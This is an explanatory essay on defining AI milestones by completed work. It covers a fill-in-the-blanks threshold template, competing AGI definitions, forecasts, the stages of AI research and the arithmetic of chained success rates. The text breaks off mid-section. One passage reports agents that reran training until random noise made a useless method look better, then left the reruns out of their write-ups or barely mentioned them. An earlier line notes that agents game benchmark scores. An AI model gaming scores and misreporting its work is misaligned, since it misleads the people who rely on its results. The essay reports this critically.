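# Functional Criteria for Strategic AI Thresholds: When Can a System Complete a Full Cycle of High-Value Cognitive Work on Its Own?

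## What a functional threshold is

A functional threshold is an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone defined by a specific piece of work. A system passes it once it can do that work, regardless of its internal design or how narrow its other abilities are. One example is being able to take a machine-learning study from question to usable result. Being "as intelligent as a person" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify a piece of work. Planners in governments and companies can use functional thresholds as triggers, meaning observable events that should make them revise a plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, decision-makers revisit any plan that assumes slow progress.

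The most demanding functional thresholds concern whether a system can complete a full cycle of work alone, from deciding what to do to delivering a checked result that others can use. Many systems can help with a stage or two, but that doesn't meet such a threshold. Describing exactly what the full cycle involves requires some specific terms.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools and software that let it take many steps towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. By itself it can only write, so software called the scaffold carries out actions for it. The scaffold gives the model the goal, instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model outputs text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The scaffold runs the tool and adds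 the result to what the model reads next. This loop repeats, perhaps thousands of times in a long job, until the model outputs that the job is finished or a limit on time or money stops it. The scaffold also stores notes, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it may run several agents at the same time.

Definitions of "agent" vary considerably. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and also find it among today's leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A system could fit Anthropic's description and still stop every few minutes to ask a person for a decision, so a planner can infer little from the label "agent" about how much of a job the system can do alone. A model that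 fails with one scaffold may also succeed with another, and the cost of a run changes with the scaffold. A functional threshold therefore applies to the whole system, including the scaffold.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are popular because they let people compare systems easily and often. But the person who writes a benchmark task has already done much of what makes real work hard: choosing a problem worth solving, making sure it has a solution, collecting the materials and deciding what a right answer looks like. The score measures how often a system completes the rest. In a real project, the worker also has to choose the problem, and has no answer key for checking the result before colleagues or customers rely on it.

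Scores also lose their meaning over time. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into models' training data. Agents sometimes find shortcuts that raise a score without doing the task, and Lassiter and Bent note that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) judged existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring how far AI research had become automated. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, covers an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

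### Other places to draw the line

A regulator who wants a threshold that is easy to administer might base it on inputs, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can count these before the model exists, so a rule based on them can take effect early. Sarma and colleagues rightly call such thresholds crude. The same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability, developers can design around the limit, and outsiders often cannot verify the figures. A compute threshold is useful for triggering closer inspection, but it does not measure what a system can do.

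A threshold on test scores ("90 per cent on benchmark B") comes closer because it concerns behaviour, but it has every weakness of the benchmark. A threshold on general intelligence is broad enough to matter, but researchers disagree about what would satisfy it. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related ideas, from doing most economically valuable work to matching an educated adult across ten areas of cognition.

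Another group of thresholds concerns AI's effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it enters widely used products and when society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages can be long. US factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster than wiring. A functional threshold belongs at the start of this sequence, so crossing it can warn of later effects but does not prove that jobs or growth have changed.

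### A sentence with blanks

"AI can do research" is too loose to test. One way to tighten a claim of this kind is to force it into a fixed form:

> In domain D, a system completes cycle C, with inputs I and no later help, at success rate R and cost K.

Anyone who announces that a system has crossed a threshold should be able to fill in every blank, and two people who disagree can check which blank they filled in differently. For example, the trigger about software projects lasting several weeks specifies a domain and, roughly, a cycle, but not the success rate or the cost.

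As an example, three machine-learning researchers spend three months testing whether a language model can learn as well from a tenth of the usual training text if a good filter selects it. They read earlier work, choose four filters, write the code and train dozens of small models. One filter looks very effective until someone finds that its training text included test questions. They fix the error, rerun everything, find a smaller but real gain, and release a paper with code that another team uses. The table fills in the blanks for an AI system doing this project in their place, and its numbers are only illustrative.

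| Blank | What it settles | In the three-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Domain D | The field within which the claim holds | Experimental machine learning on language models; no chip design, no pure theory |
| Cycle C | Where the work starts and ends | From choosing what to test to a checked result and code that another team can use |
| Inputs I | Everything the system receives at the start | A one-paragraph brief, the published literature, standard software, a fixed budget of computing |
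| No later help | What people may do after the start | Nothing: no hints, no repairs, no picking the best of ten drafts |
| Success rate R | How often the result is good enough | Eight of ten different projects of this kind pass expert review |
| Cost K | The full price of one attempt | Less than nine months of a researcher's pay |

The blanks depend on each other. If the brief names the four filters and warns about leaked test questions, it leaves the system a much easier job, even though the cycle has the same name. Readers therefore can't judge a claim about C without seeing I. They also need to know the domain, because success on this project, whose outcome a computer can measure in hours, gives little reason to expect success on a study that has to follow patients for years.

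The condition on later help excludes a good deal of impressive work. Sarma and colleagues report that language models wrote most of the prose of their study in late 2025. The models did not complete the cycle, because the researchers set the outline, corrected drafts over dozens of exchanges and checked every reference, some of which turned out not to exist.

The cost of a finished project depends on the success rate. If each attempt costs K and succeeds independently with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average for one success, so a finished project costs K/R on average. If a researcher costs $25,000 a month, the nine researcher-months in the human project cost $225,000, excluding the computing for the experiments, which either side would need. A system that costs $90,000 per attempt breaks even at a success rate of 90,000/225,000, or 40 per cent. At 50 per cent a finished project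 costs $180,000, and at 30 per cent it costs $300,000. This assumes that the system can detect its own failures. If people have to sort the good results from the bad, their time adds to K, and the sorting counts as later help. A failure that nobody detects is worse, because another team may build on it.

### Where the idea comes from

People have long described advanced AI by what it could do in the economy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, with an early version of this approach. In 1965, Simon discussed machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, in purely economic terms.

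Surveys of experts brought the approach into forecasting, largely because researchers needed wording that respondents would accept. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to ask some 550 people when AI would reach a human level, but expected the phrase "human-level intelligence" to provoke resistance. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not tell what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified "most".

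Later surveys kept the term but changed the threshold. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required machines to beat people at all tasks, and at lower cost. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023 using a similar definition, under which "unaided machines" accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", to separate what machines can do from whether they are used. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching this threshold by 2047. For the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, and it is hard to know what a forecast measures when a change of wording can move it by 69 years. In AI Futures Project's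 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the term covers only cognitive tasks, and the median forecast is 2030.

One of the narrower milestones in the 2023 survey nearly matches the sentence with blanks. Given a one-sentence description of a machine learning research question, the AI must conduct a study that helps to answer it and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input. This specifies the domain, cycle, inputs and ban on help, but not the success rate or running cost. The milestone also counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system within a year, even if it chose not to, whereas the sentence with blanks describes a system that exists. Respondents gave the milestone a 50 per cent chance of being feasible within 19 years.

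*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this threshold, which is based on effects, left too much to judgement, and he also gave a more detailed definition that is partly functional. Under that definition, AI systems could qualify by fulfilling "all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans" in developing a technology with effects on that scale. They could also qualify by performing the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, at roughly what it would cost to employ people. "Unaided" refers to what the systems could do, and scientists might still work alongside them to get faster results.

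*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) narrowed the target to a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The stated purpose was partly to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI, since something narrower could matter just as much. PASTA could also be a collection of systems, each with its own role. This is sensible, and the word "system" in the sentence with blanks should also cover such collections, so that a hundred cooperating agents may count as one system if no person has to coordinate them.

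AI companies have since turned the idea into a target with a date. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave the goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this as a fully autonomous system able to run independent research projects, with a less capable "research intern" due by September 2026. OpenAI has since said it reached the intern goal.

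The researcher goal's requirements are less settled than its date. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, which would make choosing the topic part of the cycle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one that "can work under human supervision", and gives no success rate or cost for the goal. Supervision might mean reading the finished paper or stepping in every day to fix the experiment. Only the first is compatible with a system completing the three-month project on its own.

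## Why define the threshold by function instead of general intelligence

The case for functional thresholds has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about AI depend on the effects that AI will have.
2. Large effects can come before general intelligence, after it or without it.
3. The work that a system can complete is a better guide to its effects than the generality of its intelligence.
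4. People can test a claim about completed work more reliably than a claim about general intelligence.
5. Plans should therefore rest on claims about completed work.

The argument needs the third premise, which is easy to overlook. Even if general intelligence is a poor trigger for action, completed work may not be a good one.

### What the rival definitions require

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles a functional threshold because it concerns work, but it leaves almost everything else unspecified. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and the definition includes no success rate or cost. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence,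 because people could still do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Her example does little to settle the disagreement because the definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most".

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced a single AGI threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is rated by comparison with people, as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". Generality separates systems for narrow tasks from those for a wide range of tasks. Competent AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can reach a high level of AGI while people use it only as a tool. The paper rated the leading language models of the time as "emerging".

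*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories. The project's website lists no later score.

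The total score is hard to use in planning. A system could score 70 per cent by getting perfect marks for seven abilities and none for the other three, or by being fairly good at all ten, and the two systems would be useful for very different work. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

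These definitions measure different things, so more evidence about a model can't show which of them is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) instead scores definitions on how well they would settle a public dispute over whether a given system qualifies. The table gives the scores. Its first row is the popular idea that AI becomes AGI by outperforming people on many tasks, and its last is AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning skills for unfamiliar tasks.

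| Definition | Can people test it and agree on the result? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the standard of comparison clear? | Does its meaning stay the same over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people on many tasks | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
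| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
| Chollet | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

Aguilera Briones also lists unscored questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, and who may change the rules. Because all the scores are one person's judgement and nobody has yet checked whether other scorers would agree, the scheme is more useful as a set of questions than as a measurement.

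As a test case, Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim can hold under the popular definition if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It remains undecided under the definition in OpenAI's charter because there isn't enough evidence on how far AI can replace labour. *Levels of AGI* rates the systems as "emerging", and they do not qualify as AGI under the definitions of Chollet or of Hendrycks and colleagues.

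### How much forecasts depend on the definition

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 69 years. The forecasts changed less between a similar survey in 2022 and the 2023 one, even though ChatGPT came out between the two. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2022 dates were 13 years later for tasks and 48 years later for occupations. Those surveys are now mainly of historical interest, but newer forecasts also depend on the definition.

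The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts from November, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
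|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80 per cent success | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, June 2026 | Median of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The same panel | Median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, if it happens this century |
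| A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | The same group | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

The superforecasters put 19 years between their two milestones. The forecasts are consistent because one milestone is much harder to reach than the other. But people use the phrase "AI timelines" for both, so an official who hears only one of the dates could conclude that AI is urgent or that it can wait, depending on which one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people mean by the phrase, ranging from the first AI system with some particular capability to the death of every human being.

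Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks nearly two decades before the Institute's panel expects it to beat 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations, which is an easier milestone. Timing explains some of this gap, because Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier mainly in response to a November report, published after the Institute's poll, on how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Much of the rest is probably disagreement about the facts. Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher and still puts the chance of one in 2027 below 50 per cent.

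A good definition at least shows what such a disagreement is about. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree about things like humanoid robots, companies' profit incentives and the practical knowledge that workers never write down. Evidence can bear on all of these, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what "general" means.

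Small changes in definition matter most when a milestone seems only a few years away, because they "can easily double or triple your median forecast", as Cotra wrote in another 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence. She considers AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent, a figure she calls arbitrary. She expected that within about two years AI systems would be able to make at least some progress in AI research without people, and that about two years later, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. On this forecast, a safeguard that takes three years to build would be too late for the first milestone but in time for the second.

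### Testing the premises

Most planning decisions depend on AI's effects. An official who protects a power grid needs to know whether AI can break into it, and an education ministry needs to know which jobs AI is likely to take over. Sarma and colleagues describe war games in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Presumably, each definition suggested different effects. One exception is a contract that makes someone's rights depend on AGI, because the parties need to establish whether a system is AGI, whatever its effects. They could have avoided this by writing a specific function into the contract.

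There is good evidence that AI can have large effects before it reaches general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology without being AGI under any definition, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety policies with triggers for specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy also has a trigger for the pace of AI progress, which the company crosses when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it, based on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, and the conclusion does not depend on whether Anthropic's models are generally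 intelligent.

Large effects could also come well after AGI, for example if law or strategy kept the first such system inside the company that built it. That is plausible, but nobody has observed it. The possibility that large effects occur without AGI ever arriving is even more speculative, but the argument does not depend on it, because effects that come before AGI are enough to make AGI a bad trigger.

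The premise that completed work is a good guide to effects is weaker. A system may be able to do a job for years before anyone lets it. Capability predicts effects best where the organisation that has the system would also be the one to use it. Planned Obsolescence gives this as a reason to expect rapid automation inside the AI industry, where Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use by more than a couple of years. A hospital faces more obstacles. Even so, evidence of completed work is usually more directly relevant to a decision than a measure of intelligence. For example, a research director who learns that a system completes three-month projects for less than a researcher's pay has a direct reason to consider hiring fewer people, which a score of 57 per cent on ten abilities wouldn't provide.

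Measuring effects directly would avoid this inference but is difficult even with inside access. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. By the time an effect is large enough to measure precisely, it may be too late to prepare for it.

The premise about testing is overstated. Aguilera Briones gave the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues the highest mark for testability, but gave only a middling one to OpenAI's charter, which looks much more like a functional threshold. A claim about work becomes testable when someone specifies the details it leaves open. A fully specified functional threshold would do well on clarity about autonomy and on the standard of comparison, and its meaning would stay the same as long as nobody rewrote it. It would do badly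 on breadth, because it covers only one domain.

A functional test made up of ten three-month projects with expert reviewers also takes far more time and money than a set of short memory and reasoning tests. Its main advantage is that planners can learn what they need from a pass without a further theory of how intelligence turns into useful work. A definition can also be less precise when it serves as a warning. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle a dispute.

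### Objections

Completing a full cycle of work might require general intelligence. The three-month machine-learning project involves reading, planning, coding, noticing leaked test questions and explaining the result to others. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and that this explained their lower success rates on long, open-ended projects. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories is further evidence of the memory gap. If a system that overcame these weaknesses would be close to AGI, a full-cycle threshold would give little extra warning.

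A project needs some general abilities but not all of them. For example, hearing counts for a tenth of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but a machine-learning study doesn't need it. A scaffold can also store notes for a model with a poor memory, or divide the work among specialised models. Hendrycks and colleagues try to discount such workarounds because they want to measure the underlying abilities, but a planner who cares about results has no reason to. Even if a project does require every general ability, testing the project directly is still sensible, because a pass would then also be evidence of general ability.

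A bigger worry is that the two milestones could come close together. Mowshowitz expects a company with a superhuman AI researcher to use it to build better AI, and so to reach AI that can do all white-collar work soon afterwards. A threshold for automated AI research would still be crossed first, but planners might have little time to act on the warning.

People who disagree about what intelligence is may disagree just as much about which domain of work matters, and a company could choose one in which its system already does well. Aguilera Briones makes the same criticism of the popular definition of AGI, under which the person making the claim selects the tasks. However, functional thresholds don't require everyone to agree on one list of domains. A defence ministry and a medical regulator can choose different domains without contradicting each other, whereas two definitions of AGI conflict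 because they define the same term. Whoever chooses the domain should still give reasons that outsiders can examine, and a company shouldn't be the only judge of a threshold it wrote for its own product.

A precise threshold may also fail to track what matters. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers defining the milestone as the ability to replace 99 per cent of current fully remote jobs. A forecaster would still have to work out how that date relates to what matters, such as the deadline for making AI safe. The forecast would also depend on the hardest 1 per cent of jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. This is a strong objection to any threshold that contains "all" or "99 per cent". A threshold based on a full cycle of work in one domain has fewer such exceptions, though a drug trial may still need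 a doctor's signature. The threshold should depend on whether the system could do each step, regardless of whether the law allows it to.

A functional threshold doesn't depend on what people count as a sign of intelligence. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which people propose a test that seems to need intelligence, then stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence once a machine passes. When computers learned to play chess, people decided that this was only a search through possible moves. The machines could still win at chess, even though people no longer took this as evidence of intelligence.

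The threshold can also be lowered, as may have happened when OpenAI's planned autonomous researcher became one that can work under supervision. The remedy is to publish the filled-in blanks in advance, record and date every change, and apply changes only to later tests. Some changes will be necessary, for instance when test questions leak, and the record lets outsiders distinguish these from convenient ones.

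The most serious difficulty is that a list of functions covers only what its authors thought of. A generally capable system could do important things that nobody put on the list, and a planner who watched only the listed functions would get no warning. One response is to test how well a system learns unfamiliar work, for example by keeping the test field secret in advance and then giving the system the same briefing and materials as a new employee. This helps, but the test still covers only fields that people thought to choose.

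Another response is to define a function so broad that it requires general ability. For example, Cotra's milestone of AI systems that could sustain themselves without people would require them to repair power plants, find new raw materials and survive dangers nobody had listed. But nobody can run that test. A functional threshold becomes harder to test as it gets broader, so it can't fully replace a measure of general ability.

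Functional thresholds are still the better triggers for particular plans, but planners also need broad measures to detect when their list of thresholds may be out of date. A large rise in a score like that of Hendrycks and colleagues would be a reason to look for new functions to test, even if the system had not passed any existing threshold.

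## What a full cycle of work includes

A full cycle of work runs from choosing what to do to producing a checked, usable result. A system can handle a task, a workflow or a job without completing a full cycle.

A task is a bounded piece of work whose goal is set by someone else, such as writing a script that removes duplicate passages from training text. A workflow is a set order for doing tasks. For example, a research team might put every new dataset through duplicate removal, then filtering, then a search for leaked test questions. Software can run this workflow unattended for years, but it won't detect that a project needed a different dataset. A job is everything an employer pays one person to do. One of the three researchers on the three-month machine-learning project may also interview applicants and maintain the group's computers, and none of them completes the cycle alone. An AI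 system could therefore complete the cycle without being able to do any of their jobs. A system that can replace a specialist who only writes code could still be far from completing a cycle.

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs down into tasks, and their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes O\*NET's entries as far too broad for tracking AI research. The closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task, developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, tend to be too narrow. Brand and Burnham examined benchmarks of economically valuable work and found the tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation", according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

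### The stages of AI research

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposed a list of over sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies, grouped into six categories that correspond to parts of the research cycle. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. In the "Run" category, for example, the inputs might be a benchmark and its supporting software, and the output a set of final results. The table extends this to all six categories, using the short definitions that OpenAI gave when it applied the taxonomy to its own research.

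| Stage | What it covers | Takes in | Hands on | In the three-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | A field, earlier results, a budget | A question worth the cost | Choosing to test whether a well-filtered tenth of the text is enough |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The question | A plan for the experiments | Picking four filters and a fair comparison |
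| Build | Code and datasets | The plan | Working code and data | Writing the filters and preparing the text |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Code, data, computing time | Raw results | Training dozens of small models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Raw results | A conclusion, or a reason to go back | Finding the leaked test questions, then a smaller but real gain |
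| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The conclusion and its evidence | Something others can act on | Releasing the paper and the code |

The researchers went through some of these stages more than once. When the leak came to light during Analyse, they went back to Build, then repeated Run and Analyse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also describes results feeding into new ideas, but it uses only four stages: ideas, experiment design, running and analysis. Its design stage includes coding and collecting data. It has no stage for communication, so a system could complete all four without giving other teams anything they can use.

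The stages also take very different amounts of time. AI researchers told Epoch AI in earlier interviews that they form hypotheses quickly and spend much longer implementing them, though both are crucial. An AI system that took over implementation could save most of a project's working hours, but a person would still have to supply the question for every project.

A cycle doesn't need all sixty tasks. The Run stage includes keeping large computing clusters healthy and public products online, and a small research project may involve neither. AI systems might also skip some of the tasks that people do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. It also acknowledges that AI could make progress using methods that look nothing like human research. A threshold should therefore define where the cycle starts and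 ends, but not how the system completes it. The six stages are still useful for working out where an attempt failed.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (autonomous, with "little or no human involvement"), and suggested tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective. Even perfectly accurate ratings would be a poor guide to whether AI can complete a full cycle. If AI automated 57 of 60 tasks but every project needed at least one of the other three, AI could not complete any project alone.

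### Where the cycle starts and stops

A full cycle starts with a brief that names a field and leaves the system to choose the question, such as "find ways to train models on less text". Human researchers also get a field and a budget from someone, so requiring an AI system to start with nothing would be unreasonable. A narrower brief, such as "raise this model's score on this test" or "find out whether a filtered tenth of the text is enough", already contains the question. Whoever wrote it has done much of the Decide stage, where a poor choice can waste all the work that follows.

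OpenAI's "research intern" starts later in the cycle, after people have chosen the question. People direct such a system and specify its tasks clearly, though some of the tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The milestone in the 2023 survey of AI researchers also starts from a given question. Such systems could still matter a lot, because a laboratory with a backlog of good questions could work on hundreds at once. Its progress would then depend on how quickly people could produce good questions, a limit that wouldn't apply to a system that could choose its own.

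The loosest standard for the end of the cycle is a finished paper. In the three-month project, a system could have met it by writing up the filter whose training text included test questions. Requiring a checked result rules this out. Requiring other people to use the result goes too far, because use depends partly on fashion and marketing, so a sound finding may go unread for years while a flawed one spreads quickly. "A result that others can use" is a better standard because a second team can test it by running the code and seeing whether the gain appears again. The system must check its own work before delivering it. An outside team that grades the delivered work is testing the claim about the system and isn't part of the cycle.

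A system also needs to recognise failure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents based on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. When the agents struggled, they reran nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Transcripts showed that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

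A project can complete a full cycle without ending in an improvement. If the researchers had found good evidence that none of the four filters helped, other teams could have avoided wasting time on them. A system that reports "my code never worked" hasn't completed a cycle, but because it recognised the failure, its user loses only the time and money spent on the attempt.

These choices can change whether a system meets the threshold. Suppose a system attempts 100 projects like the three-month one, and the threshold is 80 successes. The counts below are invented.

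| What the system gets | What counts as success | Successes | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question | A finished paper | 90 | Yes |
| A question | A paper whose result survives an expert check | 60 | No |
| A question | A sound result, plus code that another team can run | 50 | No |
| A field and a budget | The same, on a question that experts consider worth the cost | 30 | No |

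Here, 30 of the 90 papers contain a serious error. If the system caught 20 of them and restarted those projects, and half of the new attempts worked, the number of sound papers would rise from 60 to 70. If it also withheld the second attempts that failed, the number of misleading papers would fall from 30 to 10.

### The arithmetic of chained stages

If each of six stages succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole project succeeds with probability *p*⁶. At 90 per cent per stage, the project succeeds 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Raising that to 90 per cent requires each stage to succeed about 98 per cent of the time (the sixth root of 0.9).

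Averages across stages hide the weakest one. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at five stages and 50 per cent at the sixth averages 91 per cent, but it completes only 48 per cent of projects. Making the five strong stages perfect would raise the completion rate to 50 per cent, while improving the weak stage to 90 per cent would raise it to 86 per cent. OpenAI also says that a failure at any part of the research process can hold back the entire loop.

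Small error rates also compound over long chains of work. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark considers AI systems that build their own successors, with a technique for keeping them aligned with human intentions that is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation. Accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500.

A real project's success rate can be higher or lower than the product of its stages' success rates. Every row below starts with six stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time.

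| Assumption | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Stages fail independently, with no retries | 53% |
| The system notices half of its failures and retries each of those once | 71% |
| The system notices every failure and retries it once | 94% |
| All the failures fall on the same projects | 90% |
| No two failures fall on the same project | 40% |
| Unnoticed flaws reduce the last three stages to 80 per cent | 37% |

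The two rows on retries use the formula *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp* for each stage, where *d* is the share of failures that the system notices. With *p* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, a stage's success rate rises from 90 to 94.5 per cent. The formula assumes that the system never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is often too optimistic, because a system that failed because it misunderstood statistics will probably make the same mistake again.

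The same blind spot can affect the checking. An agent that prepared the training text without considering leaks may not look for them afterwards. If two independent checks each catch 80 per cent of errors, 4 per cent get past both. If the checks miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 20 per cent get through.

Retries do harm when the only check is a noisy score. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of a useless method have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 20 runs will score about 1.9 points above the method's true level, so a system that reports only that run makes 20 failures look like a success. The agents that Owen and Bye tested did much the same.

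Correlated failures can raise or lower the overall success rate. If the system fails at every stage on one project in ten and succeeds at every stage on the other nine, each stage has a 90 per cent success rate and so does the whole project. If each of the six stages instead fails on a different tenth of the projects, 60 per cent of projects fail. Without retries, a 90 per cent success rate at each stage can therefore produce any overall rate from 40 to 90 per cent.

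The last row of the table concerns errors that pass from one stage to the next. Tests of a single stage usually supply clean inputs. In a real project, the Analyse stage uses the output of Run, which in turn depends on the output of Build, including any unnoticed flaws. Stage scores alone therefore can't establish the success rate R in the sentence with blanks, and evaluators have to measure it on complete attempts.

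### Whether an optimisation loop is a full cycle

Automated optimisation loops are a hard case because they run unattended and produce results that people use. Each loop proposes a change, runs it, scores it and keeps it if the score improves.

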